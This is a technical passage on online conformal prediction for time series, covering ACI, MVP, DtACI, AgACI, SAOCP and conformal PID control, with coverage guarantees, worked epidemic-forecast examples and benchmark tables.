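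Low coverage over a short stretch may be due to chance rather than faulty intervals. If each week's interval missed independently with probability 10%, about 7% of ten-week stretches would still contain three or more misses. Dependence between weeks changes how much coverage varies by chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out this variation for ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on one period and tested on the next. When the dependence is very strong, coverage in the test period may not follow a bell curve, so the usual error bars around it would be misleading.

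### Why nobody can promise coverage every week

A planner would prefer a promise that each week's interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Without assumptions about the data, only useless intervals can keep that promise. Any interval that is neither empty nor infinite includes at least one value and excludes at least one. If the outcome can be anything, the data could come from a process that always produces the excluded value, making the coverage probability that week zero. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* begins its formal single-round analysis with the same two values, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also treats a one-step guarantee as impossible for arbitrary sequences.

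Choosing the interval at random does not help much. To contain any given outcome with probability 90%, however large that outcome is, the interval must have no upper limit at least 90% of the time, which is the cheating strategy again. Capping the interval at a state's population would not make it more useful.

A guarantee on the average over time is possible because hits in later weeks can make up for a miss.

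### Coverage at each threshold

Bastani and colleagues propose a stricter standard called threshold-calibrated coverage. They group the weeks by the threshold that set the interval and require coverage near the target within each group. This rules out meeting the long-run target by mixing infinite and empty intervals, because coverage is 100% among the infinite intervals and 0% among the empty ones.

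The MVP (multivalid prediction) algorithm rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and divides that range into buckets, usually 40. For each bucket, it tracks how far the number of hits is above or below the target, counting only the weeks whose threshold came from that bucket. It then looks for two neighboring buckets, one with a surplus of hits and one with a deficit, and picks at random between a threshold just below their shared border and one exactly on it. The threshold is 0 if every bucket has a surplus and 1 if every bucket has a deficit.

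The two candidate thresholds are almost equal, so nearly every outcome is a hit for both or a miss for both. The random choice between them only decides which bucket the result counts toward. MVP sets the probabilities so that, on average, neither a hit nor a miss adds to the overall imbalance.

Bastani and colleagues prove that coverage in a bucket used n times approaches the target at a rate close to 1/√n, as long as the scores do not bunch at single values. No method can beat that rate, since chance alone causes errors of this size. But two years of weekly forecasts spread over 40 buckets average fewer than three per bucket. Even with four buckets of 26 weeks each, coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

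### Does ACI find the right level or only offset its mistakes?

The same paper raises the objection that ACI may oscillate around the ideal level. ACI's proof shows only that an excess of misses eventually forces hits, not that the level ever gets near the ideal one. So ACI could in principle behave much like the cheating forecaster.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a sequence of scores that rises in 5,283 equal steps from 0 to 0.5, so every new score is larger than all before it. They ran ACI on it with a step size of 0.005 and a maximum half-width of 1, and most of its intervals had that maximum half-width. Occasionally the threshold dropped, the interval missed the outcome, and the threshold went back up. ACI's intervals had an average width of 1.839, out of a possible 2. MVP's thresholds followed the scores closely, and its intervals had an average width of 0.526. Intervals just wide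 enough to contain each outcome would have averaged 0.5.

ACI fails here because no past score is large enough to serve as its margin. A quantile tracker with η = 0.005 would stay within about 0.005 of the rising scores. To follow them up to 0.5, it would need about 100 more misses than the target allows, so it would miss about 12% of the time instead of 10%. The experiment is therefore evidence against adjusting ranks when errors rise steadily, not against online adjustment in general.

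In their 2022 paper, Gibbs and Candès responded to the objection with a check on real data. They took the four stocks from their first paper and grouped the days by working level. If the method merely reacted to its own mistakes, coverage would be too high on days with a low level and too low on days with a high one. Instead, it was almost exactly 90% in a large majority of the groups. They also ran simulations in which they knew the ideal level, and the working level followed it through gradual and sudden shifts. MVP's level followed the ideal only when the data did not shift, and on the stock data MVP often did no better than a fixed level.

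This reply is mostly convincing for stock volatility, though the check used a newer version of ACI that tunes its own step size, and the rule with a fixed γ might do worse. The check also had thousands of trading days to divide into groups, while a state with two years of weekly forecasts has too few weeks to repeat it. The objection still applies to the first weeks of an epidemic wave, when errors repeatedly exceed all earlier ones, much as in the sequence that Bastani and colleagues constructed.

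### Why a tight average makes the intervals fluctuate

Some oscillation is unavoidable for any method with a guarantee as tight as ACI's. Suppose the data were independent draws from one distribution and every interval had exactly a 90% chance of containing its outcome. The number of misses would still differ from αT by about √(α(1 − α)T), which is 3 misses over two years of weekly data and 30 over 10,000 forecasts. Under ACI with γ = 0.05, the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than 2.9. To stay within that limit, ACI must widen its intervals after a chance run of misses, even though the distribution has not changed.

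Gui and colleagues prove that no design can avoid this. They consider methods whose average miss rate over T weeks stays within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, and compare them with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution. When β is at most 1/2, a method can meet this guarantee and still match the ideal forecaster on independent data about as well as split conformal prediction does. When β is above 1/2, the number of weeks in which only one of the two covers the outcome must grow at least as fast as T^β. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1, so it disagrees with the ideal forecaster in at least a fixed share of weeks, however long it runs.

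They also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It issues ordinary split conformal intervals until one more miss would break the agreed limit, and then issues an infinite interval. If one more hit would break the limit on the other side, it issues an empty interval. They illustrate these growth-rate results with simulations of 250,000 steps, but the results do not establish how much a forecaster loses over a hundred weeks. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a related question: how much larger prediction sets must be to keep the miss count within its quota throughout.

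### Stronger guarantees when the shift is limited

Any claim about coverage in a single week requires an assumption about how the data change. In their first paper, Gibbs and Candès assumed a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state, such as "calm" or "surge", changes from week to week with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Given the states, the weekly data are independent. They also assumed that the conformity score and the list of past scores never change, and that ACI has been running long enough for the effect of its starting level to wear off.

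Let D be the average change in the ideal level from one week to the next, and let L limit how steeply the miss probability changes with the working level. Then the average squared difference between the week's miss probability and α is at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The first term is the error from adapting too slowly, and it falls as γ grows. The second is the error from moving the level when nothing has changed, and it rises with γ. The sum is smallest at γ = √(2D), so the best step size is larger when the shift is faster.

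The formula explains the trade-off well, but the bounds it gives are loose. If L = 1 and the ideal level moves by only 0.001 a week on average, the best step size γ is about 0.045, and the bound still allows a typical coverage error of 21 percentage points. With γ = 0.005, it allows 45 points under the same shift and 5 points under no shift.

In the same model, Gibbs and Candès also bound the probability that the miss rate over T weeks differs from its target by ε or more. This probability is at most 2exp(−Tε²/8) plus a term that depends on the shift. When ε is 10 percentage points, the first term alone takes about 2,950 weeks, or 57 years, to fall to 5%.

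The assumptions also exclude the hardest weeks of an epidemic, when a surge produces errors well beyond anything in the list. They require every state to have an ideal level strictly between 0 and 1 that gives exact coverage, and no such level exists during such a surge. In their 2022 paper, Gibbs and Candès concede that nobody can reasonably expect these conditions to hold in practice. For their self-tuning version, they prove a bound over short intervals that doesn't require a hidden Markov model or a fixed base forecaster. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the original bound to outcomes that arrive late, with the shift measured over the whole delay.

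Liang and colleagues assume instead that the weeks are independent but that their distribution may change. Their method, DriftOCP, keeps one threshold and tracks the share of misses over recent stretches of every length. When the share in any stretch seems too far from the target to be due to chance, the method discards the old data and recalibrates. If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T weeks, the average weekly coverage gap is of order √((N + 1)/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on that order. Unlike in ACI's guarantee, a week of overcoverage cannot cancel a week of undercoverage.

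For four changes in two years, the formula gives 0.22 before any constants are included, so it guarantees little for such a record. The theorem's alarm threshold is also far too high for weekly use, because even an unbroken run of misses would take nearly 1,000 weeks to trigger it. Epidemic forecast errors also come in runs, which violates the assumption of independence.

*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) allows some dependence between weeks but requires the distribution to drift smoothly. It calibrates on a moving window whose best length grows more slowly than the length of the record, T. For example, it grows like T^(2/3) when the drift has one degree of smoothness. For two years of weekly data, that suggests a window of about 22 weeks, up to an unknown constant factor. A new variant that changes the forecast errors within a week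 or two would violate the assumption of smooth drift.

### Coverage in particular kinds of weeks

Another approach also allows arbitrary data but requires average coverage within groups of weeks that the forecaster names in advance. The forecaster need only be able to tell which groups a week belongs to before its outcome is known. For epidemics, one group could be the weeks in which reported cases have been rising. MVP can meet the requirement for groups together with the one for each threshold, and Bastani and colleagues call coverage that meets both "multivalid". In a test on one stock, they added noise on trading days whose number was divisible by 2, by 3 and so on up to 20. ACI's overall coverage was on target, but its coverage was too low on most of these groups, by as much as 20 percentage points. MVP's coverage was close to the target on all of them.

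*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the quantile tracker in the same direction. The threshold for each week is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the week belongs to. A forecaster might use one adjustment for all weeks and a second for weeks of rising cases. Any miss then raises the first adjustment, and a miss in a week of rising cases also raises the second.

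The telescoping argument then works for each group separately. The excess of misses in weeks of rising cases equals the total change in the second adjustment divided by the step size. But it is harder to show that this adjustment stays bounded than it is for a single threshold, because the threshold can be moderate while one adjustment is very large and the other very negative. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that the adjustments grow no faster than √T, which is enough for coverage in a group to approach the target if the group keeps making up a steady share of the weeks. In their experiments with groups that have all-or-nothing membership, the adjustments stayed far smaller than this bound. They conjecture that a better bound holds for such groups but could not prove it.

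## Choosing how fast the interval adapts

ACI's long-run guarantee holds for any positive step size γ, so forecasters can't use it to choose one. Intervals can stay too narrow for most of a wave if γ is small, and their widths jump from week to week if it is large. The formula γ = √(2D) from the hidden Markov analysis requires the average weekly shift D, which nobody knows in advance. Several later methods therefore set the step size from the data or do without one.

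### One run of misses at two step sizes

This example again uses the state with a fixed list of 100 past errors. The 90th smallest is 40 deaths, the 91st is 42, the 95th is 55, the 96th is 62, the 97th is 70, the 99th is 85 and the largest is 100. The target coverage is 90%. The new errors are 60 deaths in each of the first two weeks and below 40 in each of the next eighteen, so both step sizes give two misses and then eighteen hits.

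| Week | Result | Level, γ = 0.005 | Margin, γ = 0.005 | Level, γ = 0.05 | Margin, γ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | miss | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 2 | miss | 0.0955 | 42 | 0.055 | 55 |
| 3 | hit | 0.091 | 42 | 0.01 | 85 |
| 8 | hit | 0.0935 | 42 | 0.035 | 70 |
| 21 | – | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |

If the two misses were bad luck, the larger step more than doubled the margin for nothing.

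If a wave keeps every forecast error at 70 deaths, the interval with γ = 0.05 first contains the outcome in the third week, while the interval with γ = 0.005 misses for fourteen weeks in a row. Both then settle into cycles of nine hits and one miss, which is exactly 90% coverage. In these cycles, the margin with γ = 0.005 only moves between 62 and 70 deaths, but with γ = 0.05 it starts at infinity and shrinks to 62 before the next miss.

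A large step also has a price when nothing changes. Zaffran and colleagues prove that for exchangeable scores with known quantiles, ACI's average interval length is approximately

L₀ + Q″(1 − α) × α(1 − α)γ/2,

where L₀ is the length at a fixed level and Q″ is the second derivative of the scores' quantile function, which is positive here for standard distributions. For normally distributed errors and a 90% target, γ = 0.03 adds about 1.6%.

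When errors are correlated over time, a positive γ can shorten the intervals, but the best value is hard to guess. Zaffran and colleagues simulated series in which each error equals φ times the previous one plus noise. As φ increased, the γ that gave the shortest average intervals first rose and then fell. Under moderate dependence, the interval has to adapt quickly because each error helps predict later ones only briefly. Errors stay informative for longer when dependence is strong, and a smaller γ then gives steadier intervals.

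### Averaging copies of ACI over their whole history

To avoid choosing a single step size γ, one can run several copies of ACI in parallel, each with its own γ. Zaffran and colleagues first tried using whichever γ had given the shortest intervals so far among those with adequate past coverage. The resulting intervals contained the true value too rarely, because the interval from a γ that has just done well is slightly more likely to miss next.

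Their better method, AgACI (aggregated ACI), takes a weighted average of the copies' intervals. It averages the lower and upper ends separately, with weights that depend on each copy's pinball losses at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Averaging requires finite ends, so the user sets a limit that replaces infinite ones. In simulations with 30 copies, AgACI covered at least 89.8% of outcomes at every strength of dependence, and its median interval was the shortest among the methods that reached the target. On French electricity prices in 2019, its coverage was slightly above the target, and its intervals were a little longer than those of ACI with a well-chosen γ.

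Zaffran and colleagues did not prove that AgACI keeps ACI's long-run coverage. The telescoping argument requires a single level that changes only with hits and misses, but AgACI averages the lower and upper ends of the interval separately. Its weights also count old losses as much as recent ones, so a long quiet period can delay its response to a wave.

### DtACI and its weighting of recent weeks

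Gibbs and Candès designed dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI) to correct this delay. It runs eight copies of ACI, with γ equal to 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.016, 0.032, 0.064 and 0.128. Two further constants control the weights: a sensitivity λ (η in the original notation) and a mixing rate σ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start every copy with weight 1 and a level such as α.
2. Each week, divide each copy's weight by the sum of the weights to get its share.
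3. Average the copies' levels using these shares, and issue the interval for the average level.
4. When the outcome arrives, find β_t, the highest level at which the interval would have contained it. A copy's loss is α(β_t − its level) if its level is below β_t, and (1 − α)(its level − β_t) otherwise.
5. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−λ × its loss).
6. Take a fraction σ of every weight and divide the total equally among the copies.
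7. Update each copy's level with its own γ, according to whether its own interval would have contained the outcome.

Step 6 favours recent performance by keeping every share at σ/8 or more, so a step size that did badly for years can regain weight quickly.

Gibbs and Candès set λ and σ by choosing a window of m steps over which the method should do well. They take σ = 1/(2m) and, for k copies, λ = √(3/m) × √(log(km) + 2)/(α(1 − α)). They choose m = 500, nearly ten years of weekly data, which gives σ = 0.001 and λ ≈ 2.8 at a 90% target.

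In the third week of the wave with errors of 70, β_t is 0.04. The slow copy (γ = 0.005) is at level 0.091 and has a loss of 0.046, while the fast copy (γ = 0.05) is at level 0.01 and has a loss of 0.003. With λ = 2.8, the slow copy's weight falls by 11% relative to the fast copy's. With a shorter window of m = 50, λ would be 7.7 and the relative weight would fall by 28%. An epidemic forecaster would probably want the shorter window.

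### What DtACI guarantees over a window

The guarantee for DtACI concerns regret, which is a method's total loss minus the loss of some benchmark. Here the benchmark is any sequence of levels α*_t, such as the ideal ones. Let V be the total distance that α*_t moves during a window of m steps, and let S be the root mean square of DtACI's own losses. With the best λ and σ for that window length, DtACI's average expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most

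2S√((log(km) + 2)/m) + 4(1 + γ_max)²√((V + 1)/m).

This holds for every window of length m. The excess shrinks as the window gets longer if the ideal level moves slowly on average.

Turning this into a statement about coverage requires two more assumptions. If β_t has a probability density of at least p everywhere between 0 and 1, and the average excess loss is e, then the mean squared distance from the ideal level is at most 2e/p. If the miss probability also changes by at most L per unit of level, the mean squared coverage gap is at most 2L²e/p. Like the hidden Markov assumptions, these fail when a surge produces errors larger than all past ones, because β_t is then 0.

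The theorem also requires the largest step size to be above 1, but the grid in the experiments stops at 0.128. Adding 0.256, 0.512 and 1.024 would meet this requirement for windows of 21 steps or more. Even then, with m = 500 and a constant ideal level, the second term of the bound is 0.73, while a perfectly calibrated level has an average loss of only 0.045. The bound therefore helps explain how DtACI adapts but does not guarantee its coverage on a real epidemic record.

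With constant λ and σ, DtACI also loses ACI's exact long-run coverage. Only hits and misses move the level in ACI, so a lasting surplus of misses must shift it. The changing shares also move the level in DtACI, and these movements need not cancel out. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage approaches the target if λ and σ shrink to zero, for a version that picks one copy at random each week. They still recommend constant values, because shrinking them would give old data more influence again. In their examples, the bias from keeping the values constant was too small to matter in practice.

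### Stationary, drifting and jumping data

Gibbs and Candès also compared the coverage probabilities of MVP (the bucket method of Bastani and colleagues), AgACI and DtACI at every step of the simulations where MVP failed to follow shifts. The outcomes were independent and normal with variance 1 and a changing mean, but the prediction sets always came from a normal distribution with mean 0.

With a constant mean, MVP and AgACI did slightly better than DtACI, whose step size cannot reach zero. With a smoothly drifting mean, AgACI and DtACI did almost equally well, since one step size suits the whole series.

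DtACI did best on the simulated series whose mean jumped. In the first and last thirds of the series, the mean alternated between −0.075 and 0.075, and in the middle third between −1.5 and 1.5. AgACI was slow to raise its step size when the large jumps began. It never lowered the step size after they ended, so its coverage errors stayed large throughout the last third. Epidemics similarly alternate between quiet periods and waves, which favours DtACI, though waves also have stretches of steady growth that this simulation lacks.

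### Covering every window length at once

DtACI's user must pick the window length m. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* introduces strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), which removes this choice. SAOCP starts a new copy of a threshold tracker every week and gives it a lifetime equal to a constant times the largest power of two that divides the week's number. If the constant is 8, a copy from an odd-numbered week lasts 8 weeks, one from week 12 lasts 32, and one from week 64 lasts 512. SAOCP combines the thresholds of the active copies, weighting the copies by their losses. Each new copy starts from the previous week's combined threshold but can move away from it quickly because its first steps are large.

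Each copy uses scale-free gradient descent, which divides the usual step by the square root of the sum of all its squared gradients so far. The first step has size η, and later ones are smaller. After 100 weeks at the 10% target miss rate, a miss raises the threshold by about 0.3η.

If all scores lie between 0 and D, SAOCP's regret against the best fixed threshold is at most 15D√(m(log T + 1)) in every window of m steps, for all m at once. One step's loss cannot exceed about 0.9D at a 90% target, so the bound is too loose to be informative for records shorter than roughly 2,450 steps, or 47 years of weekly data.

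This flexibility weakens the coverage guarantee. For scale-free gradient descent alone, the proven bound on the coverage gap shrinks like T^(−1/4) log T, compared with 1/T for ACI. For SAOCP, the proof covers only a randomized variant and depends on how smoothly the weights change. The user also has to supply D, and a value based on a quiet period will be too small for an epidemic wave.

The paper tested the methods on 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, using the last 120 steps of each. The differences were largest with Prophet, a forecasting model that did poorly on these data. The last column of the table gives the largest gap between the miss rate and 10% over any 20 consecutive steps, averaged across series.

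| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Worst 20-step gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, recomputed | 59.9% | 61 points |
| DtACI on levels | 76.7% | 40 points |
| DtACI on score thresholds | 86.6% | 21 points |
| Scale-free gradient descent | 86.2% | 22 points |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 17 points |

Most of DtACI's shortfall disappeared when it tracked score thresholds instead of levels, so SAOCP's more elaborate system of lifetimes accounts for only a small part of the improvement. With a more accurate base forecaster, all three adaptive methods had similar coverage.

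### Steps that shrink over time

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) keeps the simple quantile tracker but decreases its step size η_t over time. If scores lie between 0 and B, the coverage gap after T steps is at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T). With η_t proportional to t^(−0.6), this bound shrinks like T^(−0.4).

With a suitably shrinking step, the threshold converges to the correct quantile when the data are independent draws from one distribution and that quantile is unique. With a constant step, chance runs of misses keep pushing the threshold above every possible score and runs of hits keep pushing it below all of them, so the next interval's coverage probability returns to 1 and to 0 infinitely often.

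Angelopoulos and colleagues compared decaying steps with a constant step of 0.05 on electricity demand in New South Wales, using alternate time points to estimate each interval's coverage probability. That probability stayed close to 90% with decaying steps but oscillated with the constant step. Coverage over moving windows of 1,000 points looked steadier with the constant step, but only because that step overcorrected after chance runs of misses.

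The drawback is slow adaptation to late shifts. If the step size decays as t^(−0.6), the step after two years of weekly data is about a sixteenth of the first one, so the threshold would barely adjust to a new variant in the third year. A forecaster can raise the step size again after a suspected shift. Long-run coverage still holds if such resets become rare relative to T and the steps do not shrink too fast between resets, but someone has to decide when a shift has happened. The initial step size still depends on the scale of the data.

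Podkopaev and colleagues found that shrinking steps lowered coverage in forecasts of five stock prices with a 90% target. At the shortest horizon, scale-free gradient descent, whose steps shrink, covered 79.6% of outcomes, while the constant-step tracker covered 86.0%.

### Betting instead of a step size

Podkopaev and colleagues remove the step size by treating the margin as a gambler's bet. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After M misses in t weeks, the gambler bets a fraction (M − αt)/(t + 1) of current wealth, and this amount is the next margin. A miss adds (1 − α) times the margin to the wealth, and a hit subtracts α times the margin. During a run of misses, the wealth and the fraction both rise, so the margin grows faster and faster.

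The formula also keeps coverage slightly too low as long as the intervals are not empty, because the margin is positive only while misses exceed the target rate. With a 90% target, coverage was around 88% in a simulation with two abrupt changes and 89% on electricity demand. Podkopaev and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target in the long run if the scores are bounded, even if the user doesn't know the bound.

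The starting wealth still implicitly sets a scale. If every forecast is off by 60 deaths, the first ten margins are too small to cover the outcome, and the eleventh is 68 deaths. Counting deaths in tens would shorten this delay. A forecaster with past errors could run the method on them first, but there would be none for a new disease.

### Comparing the automatic methods

*AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) describes an R package with five algorithms: ACI, AgACI, DtACI, scale-free gradient descent and SAOCP. Its simulations compare only the last four because Susmann and colleagues saw no clear way to set γ for ACI.

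They measure how much the interval's width fluctuates by its path length, the sum of the absolute changes in width from one step to the next. They also explain why neither coverage nor regret is enough alone. The cheating strategy of mixing empty and infinite intervals has the right coverage but infinite regret. If every outcome is 1 and every forecast is 0, a constant margin of 0.99 has very little regret but never contains the outcome.

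The first simulation used random-forest forecasts with errors of varying dependence. All four methods came close to the target coverage with similar average widths, though SAOCP covered slightly too little. SAOCP's intervals also fluctuated the most. In one example series, AgACI and SAOCP both covered 86.5% of outcomes, but SAOCP's path length was 80, compared with 7 for AgACI.

In the second simulation, the standard deviation of the outcomes rose from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through 500 steps. AgACI and DtACI kept coverage near the target, while SAOCP and scale-free gradient descent covered too few outcomes, even though they tended to have lower regret over short windows. The step sizes for SAOCP and scale-free gradient descent came from the largest error in the first 50 steps, before the shift. An analyst who tunes them on a quiet summer would likewise base the step sizes on errors smaller than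 those in a wave. For weekly epidemic data, DtACI and AgACI are therefore safer, and DtACI is the better of the two if quiet periods and waves alternate.

### Detecting a change in the data

All these methods respond to a change in conditions only after it affects their losses. In *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, Sun and Yu (2025) combine online conformal prediction with a model that predicts the underlying state of the series. They prove that their algorithm, CPTC, is valid under minimal assumptions, and they report better coverage and adaptivity than earlier methods on six synthetic and real datasets. In an epidemic, the states might be growth and decline. The forecaster then has to choose a state model instead of a step size, and a new variant may create a state that was absent from the model's training data.

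DriftOCP (Liang and colleagues) needs no model of the states, but it can raise an alarm only after the misses have accumulated. Other recent work addresses forecasts several steps ahead. *Conformal Prediction Tools in R* (Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga, 2026) traces online methods from ACI through AgACI and SAOCP to a 2026 method for such forecasts.

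## Anticipating errors with an integrator and a second forecasting model

ACI and the quantile tracker widen an interval only after a miss, but some misses are predictable. Epidemic models tend to err on the same side for weeks while a wave grows, and an electricity model may do badly every evening. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the quantile tracker, adds two parts to the tracker. An integrator reacts to the total excess of misses so far, and a second forecasting model, the scorecaster, predicts the size of the next conformity score.

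### From cruise control to prediction intervals

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a standard controller in engineering. A car's cruise control, for example, adjusts the throttle based on the gap between the car's speed and a target. The proportional term responds to the current gap. On a long hill, the proportional term alone can leave the car slightly too slow for the whole climb, so the integral term adds up the gaps over time and opens the throttle further the longer the shortfall lasts. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing.

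In the conformal version, the score threshold q_t plays the part of the throttle and the target is the miss rate α. With 90% intervals, the gap err_t − α is 0.9 after a miss and −0.1 after a hit. The quantile tracker is the proportional term. The integral term depends on the sum of all gaps so far,

E_t = (err_1 − α) + … + (err_t − α),

which is the number of misses in excess of the target. Six misses in 50 weeks, when the target allows five, give an excess of 1. Where a textbook controller would use the difference between the last two gaps as its derivative term, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a full forecasting model.

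The combined update is

q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(E_t).

Here q̂_{t+1} is a prediction of the threshold from past data, and the function r_t is the integrator. The term q̂_{t+1} includes both the tracker's step, η(err_t − α), and the scorecaster's prediction.

### When the integrator must force a hit

The quantile tracker is already a simple integrator. In the earlier example it started at 40 deaths with η = 10, so its margin was always 40 + 10E_t, or 67 deaths after three misses. This linear response can be too weak for very large errors. The margin would cover an error of 1,000 deaths only after an excess of 96 misses.

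Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any integrator that meets a saturation condition. For some positive constants b and c and some function h,

r_t(x) ≥ b whenever x ≥ c·h(t), and r_t(x) ≤ −b whenever x ≤ −c·h(t).

The constant b must be large enough to guarantee a hit, and it may be infinite. Once the excess of misses reaches the limit c·h(t), the next interval therefore contains the outcome. An equally large excess of hits forces a miss. The function h must never be negative or decrease, and it must grow more slowly than t, so that the permitted excess becomes a negligible share of all forecasts. If the limit grows over time, the integrator intervenes less often.

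Their example is the tangent integrator,

r_t(x) = K_I tan(x log t / (t C_sat)),

which they set to plus or minus infinity once the expression inside the tangent passes π/2 or −π/2. The constant K_I puts the correction in the units of the data. C_sat sets the limit, which is (π/2)C_sat t/log t misses.

Suppose a state has had six misses in 50 weeks, with α = 0.1, K_I = 20 deaths and C_sat = 0.25. To isolate the integrator, let q̂ stay at 40 deaths while errors grow during a wave.

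| Week | Excess of misses before it | Correction | Margin | Error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 1.0 | 6 | 46 | 60 | miss |
| 52 | 1.9 | 13 | 53 | 90 | miss |
| 53 | 2.8 | 23 | 63 | 130 | miss |
| 54 | 3.7 | 40 | 80 | 180 | miss |
| 55 | 4.6 | 93 | 133 | 240 | miss |
| 56 | 5.5 | infinite | infinite | 300 | hit |
| 57 | 5.4 | 1,101 | 1,141 | 300 | hit |
| 58 | 5.3 | 298 | 338 | 300 | hit |

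The first miss in the table adds 7 deaths to the margin, the fourth adds 53, and the fifth makes the margin infinite. So the integrator behaves like a tracker whose step size grows with the accumulated excess.

The tangent integrator can produce infinite intervals, which the tracker avoids. The software for *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) caps the tangent to keep every interval finite. An interval is then certain to contain the outcome only if the capped correction is large enough for the worst possible error, so the guarantee again depends on a bound on the scores.

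### The coverage theorem

Assume that the integrator meets the saturation condition, and that all scores and all values of q̂ lie between −b/2 and b/2. The uncapped tangent integrator has an infinite b, so any finite scores and predictions will do. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the miss rate then approaches α on every possible sequence of data. After T forecasts, it differs from α by at most

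(c·h(T) + 1)/T.

The proof shows that the excess of misses never rises more than 1 above its limit. If the excess is above the limit, the integrator adds at least b to a prediction that is no lower than −b/2. The threshold is then at least b/2, which no score exceeds, so the next forecast is a hit and the excess falls by α. If the excess is at or below the limit, one more miss raises it by only 1 − α. The same argument with the signs reversed covers an excess of hits. Dividing by T gives the bound, which shrinks to zero because h grows more slowly than T.

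The tangent integrator's bound, πC_sat/(2 log T) + 1/T, shrinks very slowly. With C_sat = 0.25, it is 9 percentage points after two years of weekly forecasts and still about 6 after ten. ACI's bound with γ = 0.05 falls from 18 points after two years to 4 after ten, so the tangent integrator has the better guarantee only on a short record.

The proof makes no assumption about the accuracy of q̂. Subtracting q̂ from both the score and the threshold turns the combined update into error integration on the leftover scores, s_t − q̂_t. A bad scorecaster only makes those leftovers larger or more erratic, and the integrator still forces a hit when the excess of misses gets too large. A method with a weaker guarantee can therefore gain this one when used as the scorecaster. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention EnbPI, whose own proof requires stationary errors.

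*Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (Li and Rodríguez, 2024) leaves the scorecaster out of its comparison on the grounds that it breaks the coverage guarantee. But the theorem does guarantee coverage when a saturating integrator runs alongside the scorecaster, though a scorecaster without one has no guarantee.

### What a bad scorecaster costs

Suppose forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 100 deaths every week, so that a constant margin of 90 gives 90% coverage. A scorecaster fitted to a spurious pattern predicts margins that alternate weekly between 50 and 130, which would cover 50% and 100% of outcomes, or 75% on average. Adding a constant 30 deaths would bring average coverage back to 90%, with margins of 80 and 160. Coverage would then alternate between 80% and 100%, and the intervals would be a third wider on average than with the constant margin of 90.

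A scorecaster can also reduce coverage on real data. When Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast Amazon's daily stock price with their usual step size, the tracker covered 89.4% of outcomes both with and without the integrator, but adding a scorecaster lowered this to 87.7%. They warn that an off-the-shelf scorecaster is unlikely to be robust enough for high-stakes problems, and that its design needs as much care as the base forecaster's.

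A scorecaster helps when the scores have a trend. In a simulation where the scores rose steadily with some noise, the tracker with half the usual step size covered 73.5% of them. Adding the integrator raised coverage to 84.6%, and adding the scorecaster as well raised it to 90.1%. Forecast errors in a growing epidemic wave are more like this sequence than like stock prices. But the simulated trend lasted for 1,000 steps, whereas in a wave a scorecaster has only a few weeks to learn the trend before it reverses.

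### The integrator on its own

A test on Google's daily stock price shows what the integrator adds without a scorecaster. Angelopoulos and colleagues deliberately gave the tracker a tenth of its usual step size, so it could not keep up with large changes. They used four base forecasters: an autoregression on the last three values, a simple trend method called Theta, Prophet, and a Transformer neural network. The target coverage was 90%.

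| Base forecaster | Coverage, tracker alone | Coverage, with integrator | Longest run of misses, tracker alone | Longest run of misses, with integrator | Average width, tracker alone | Average width, with integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregression | 89.5% | 89.6% | 6 | 3 | 19.2 | 24.7 |
| Theta | 89.1% | 89.6% | 58 | 6 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| Prophet | 88.2% | 88.8% | 31 | 13 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
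| Transformer | 81.7% | 89.7% | 106 | 10 | 281 | 108 |

The integrator shortened the longest run of misses in every case. It also narrowed the intervals for three forecasters, probably because the slow tracker had kept the intervals too wide long after a bad period ended. It widened them only for the autoregression, for which the slow tracker already worked well. The tracker's step was smaller than a forecaster would normally choose, so the table shows that an integrator can compensate for poor tuning, but not how much it adds to a well-tuned tracker.

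Toward the end of the series, coverage with the integrator began to swing. Angelopoulos and colleagues say this is partly because the integrator counts every miss since the start, so after thousands of days a cluster of recent misses hardly changes the average. They suggest counting only the misses in a recent window but do not test this.

### Half-hourly electricity demand

The main comparison with ACI used electricity demand in New South Wales, recorded every half hour from May 1996 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The base forecaster was a Transformer that predicted the whole next day in one batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues retrained it only once a day, because training takes a lot of computation, but refitted the scorecaster, a Theta model, every half hour. They also report results for an autoregression. The target coverage was again 90%.

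| Base forecaster | Method | Coverage | Median width | Average width | Longest run of misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | ACI | 89.9% | 0.426 | infinite | 3 |
| Transformer | Conformal PID | 90.1% | 0.175 | 0.174 | 2 |
| Autoregression | ACI | 89.9% | 0.406 | infinite | 3 |
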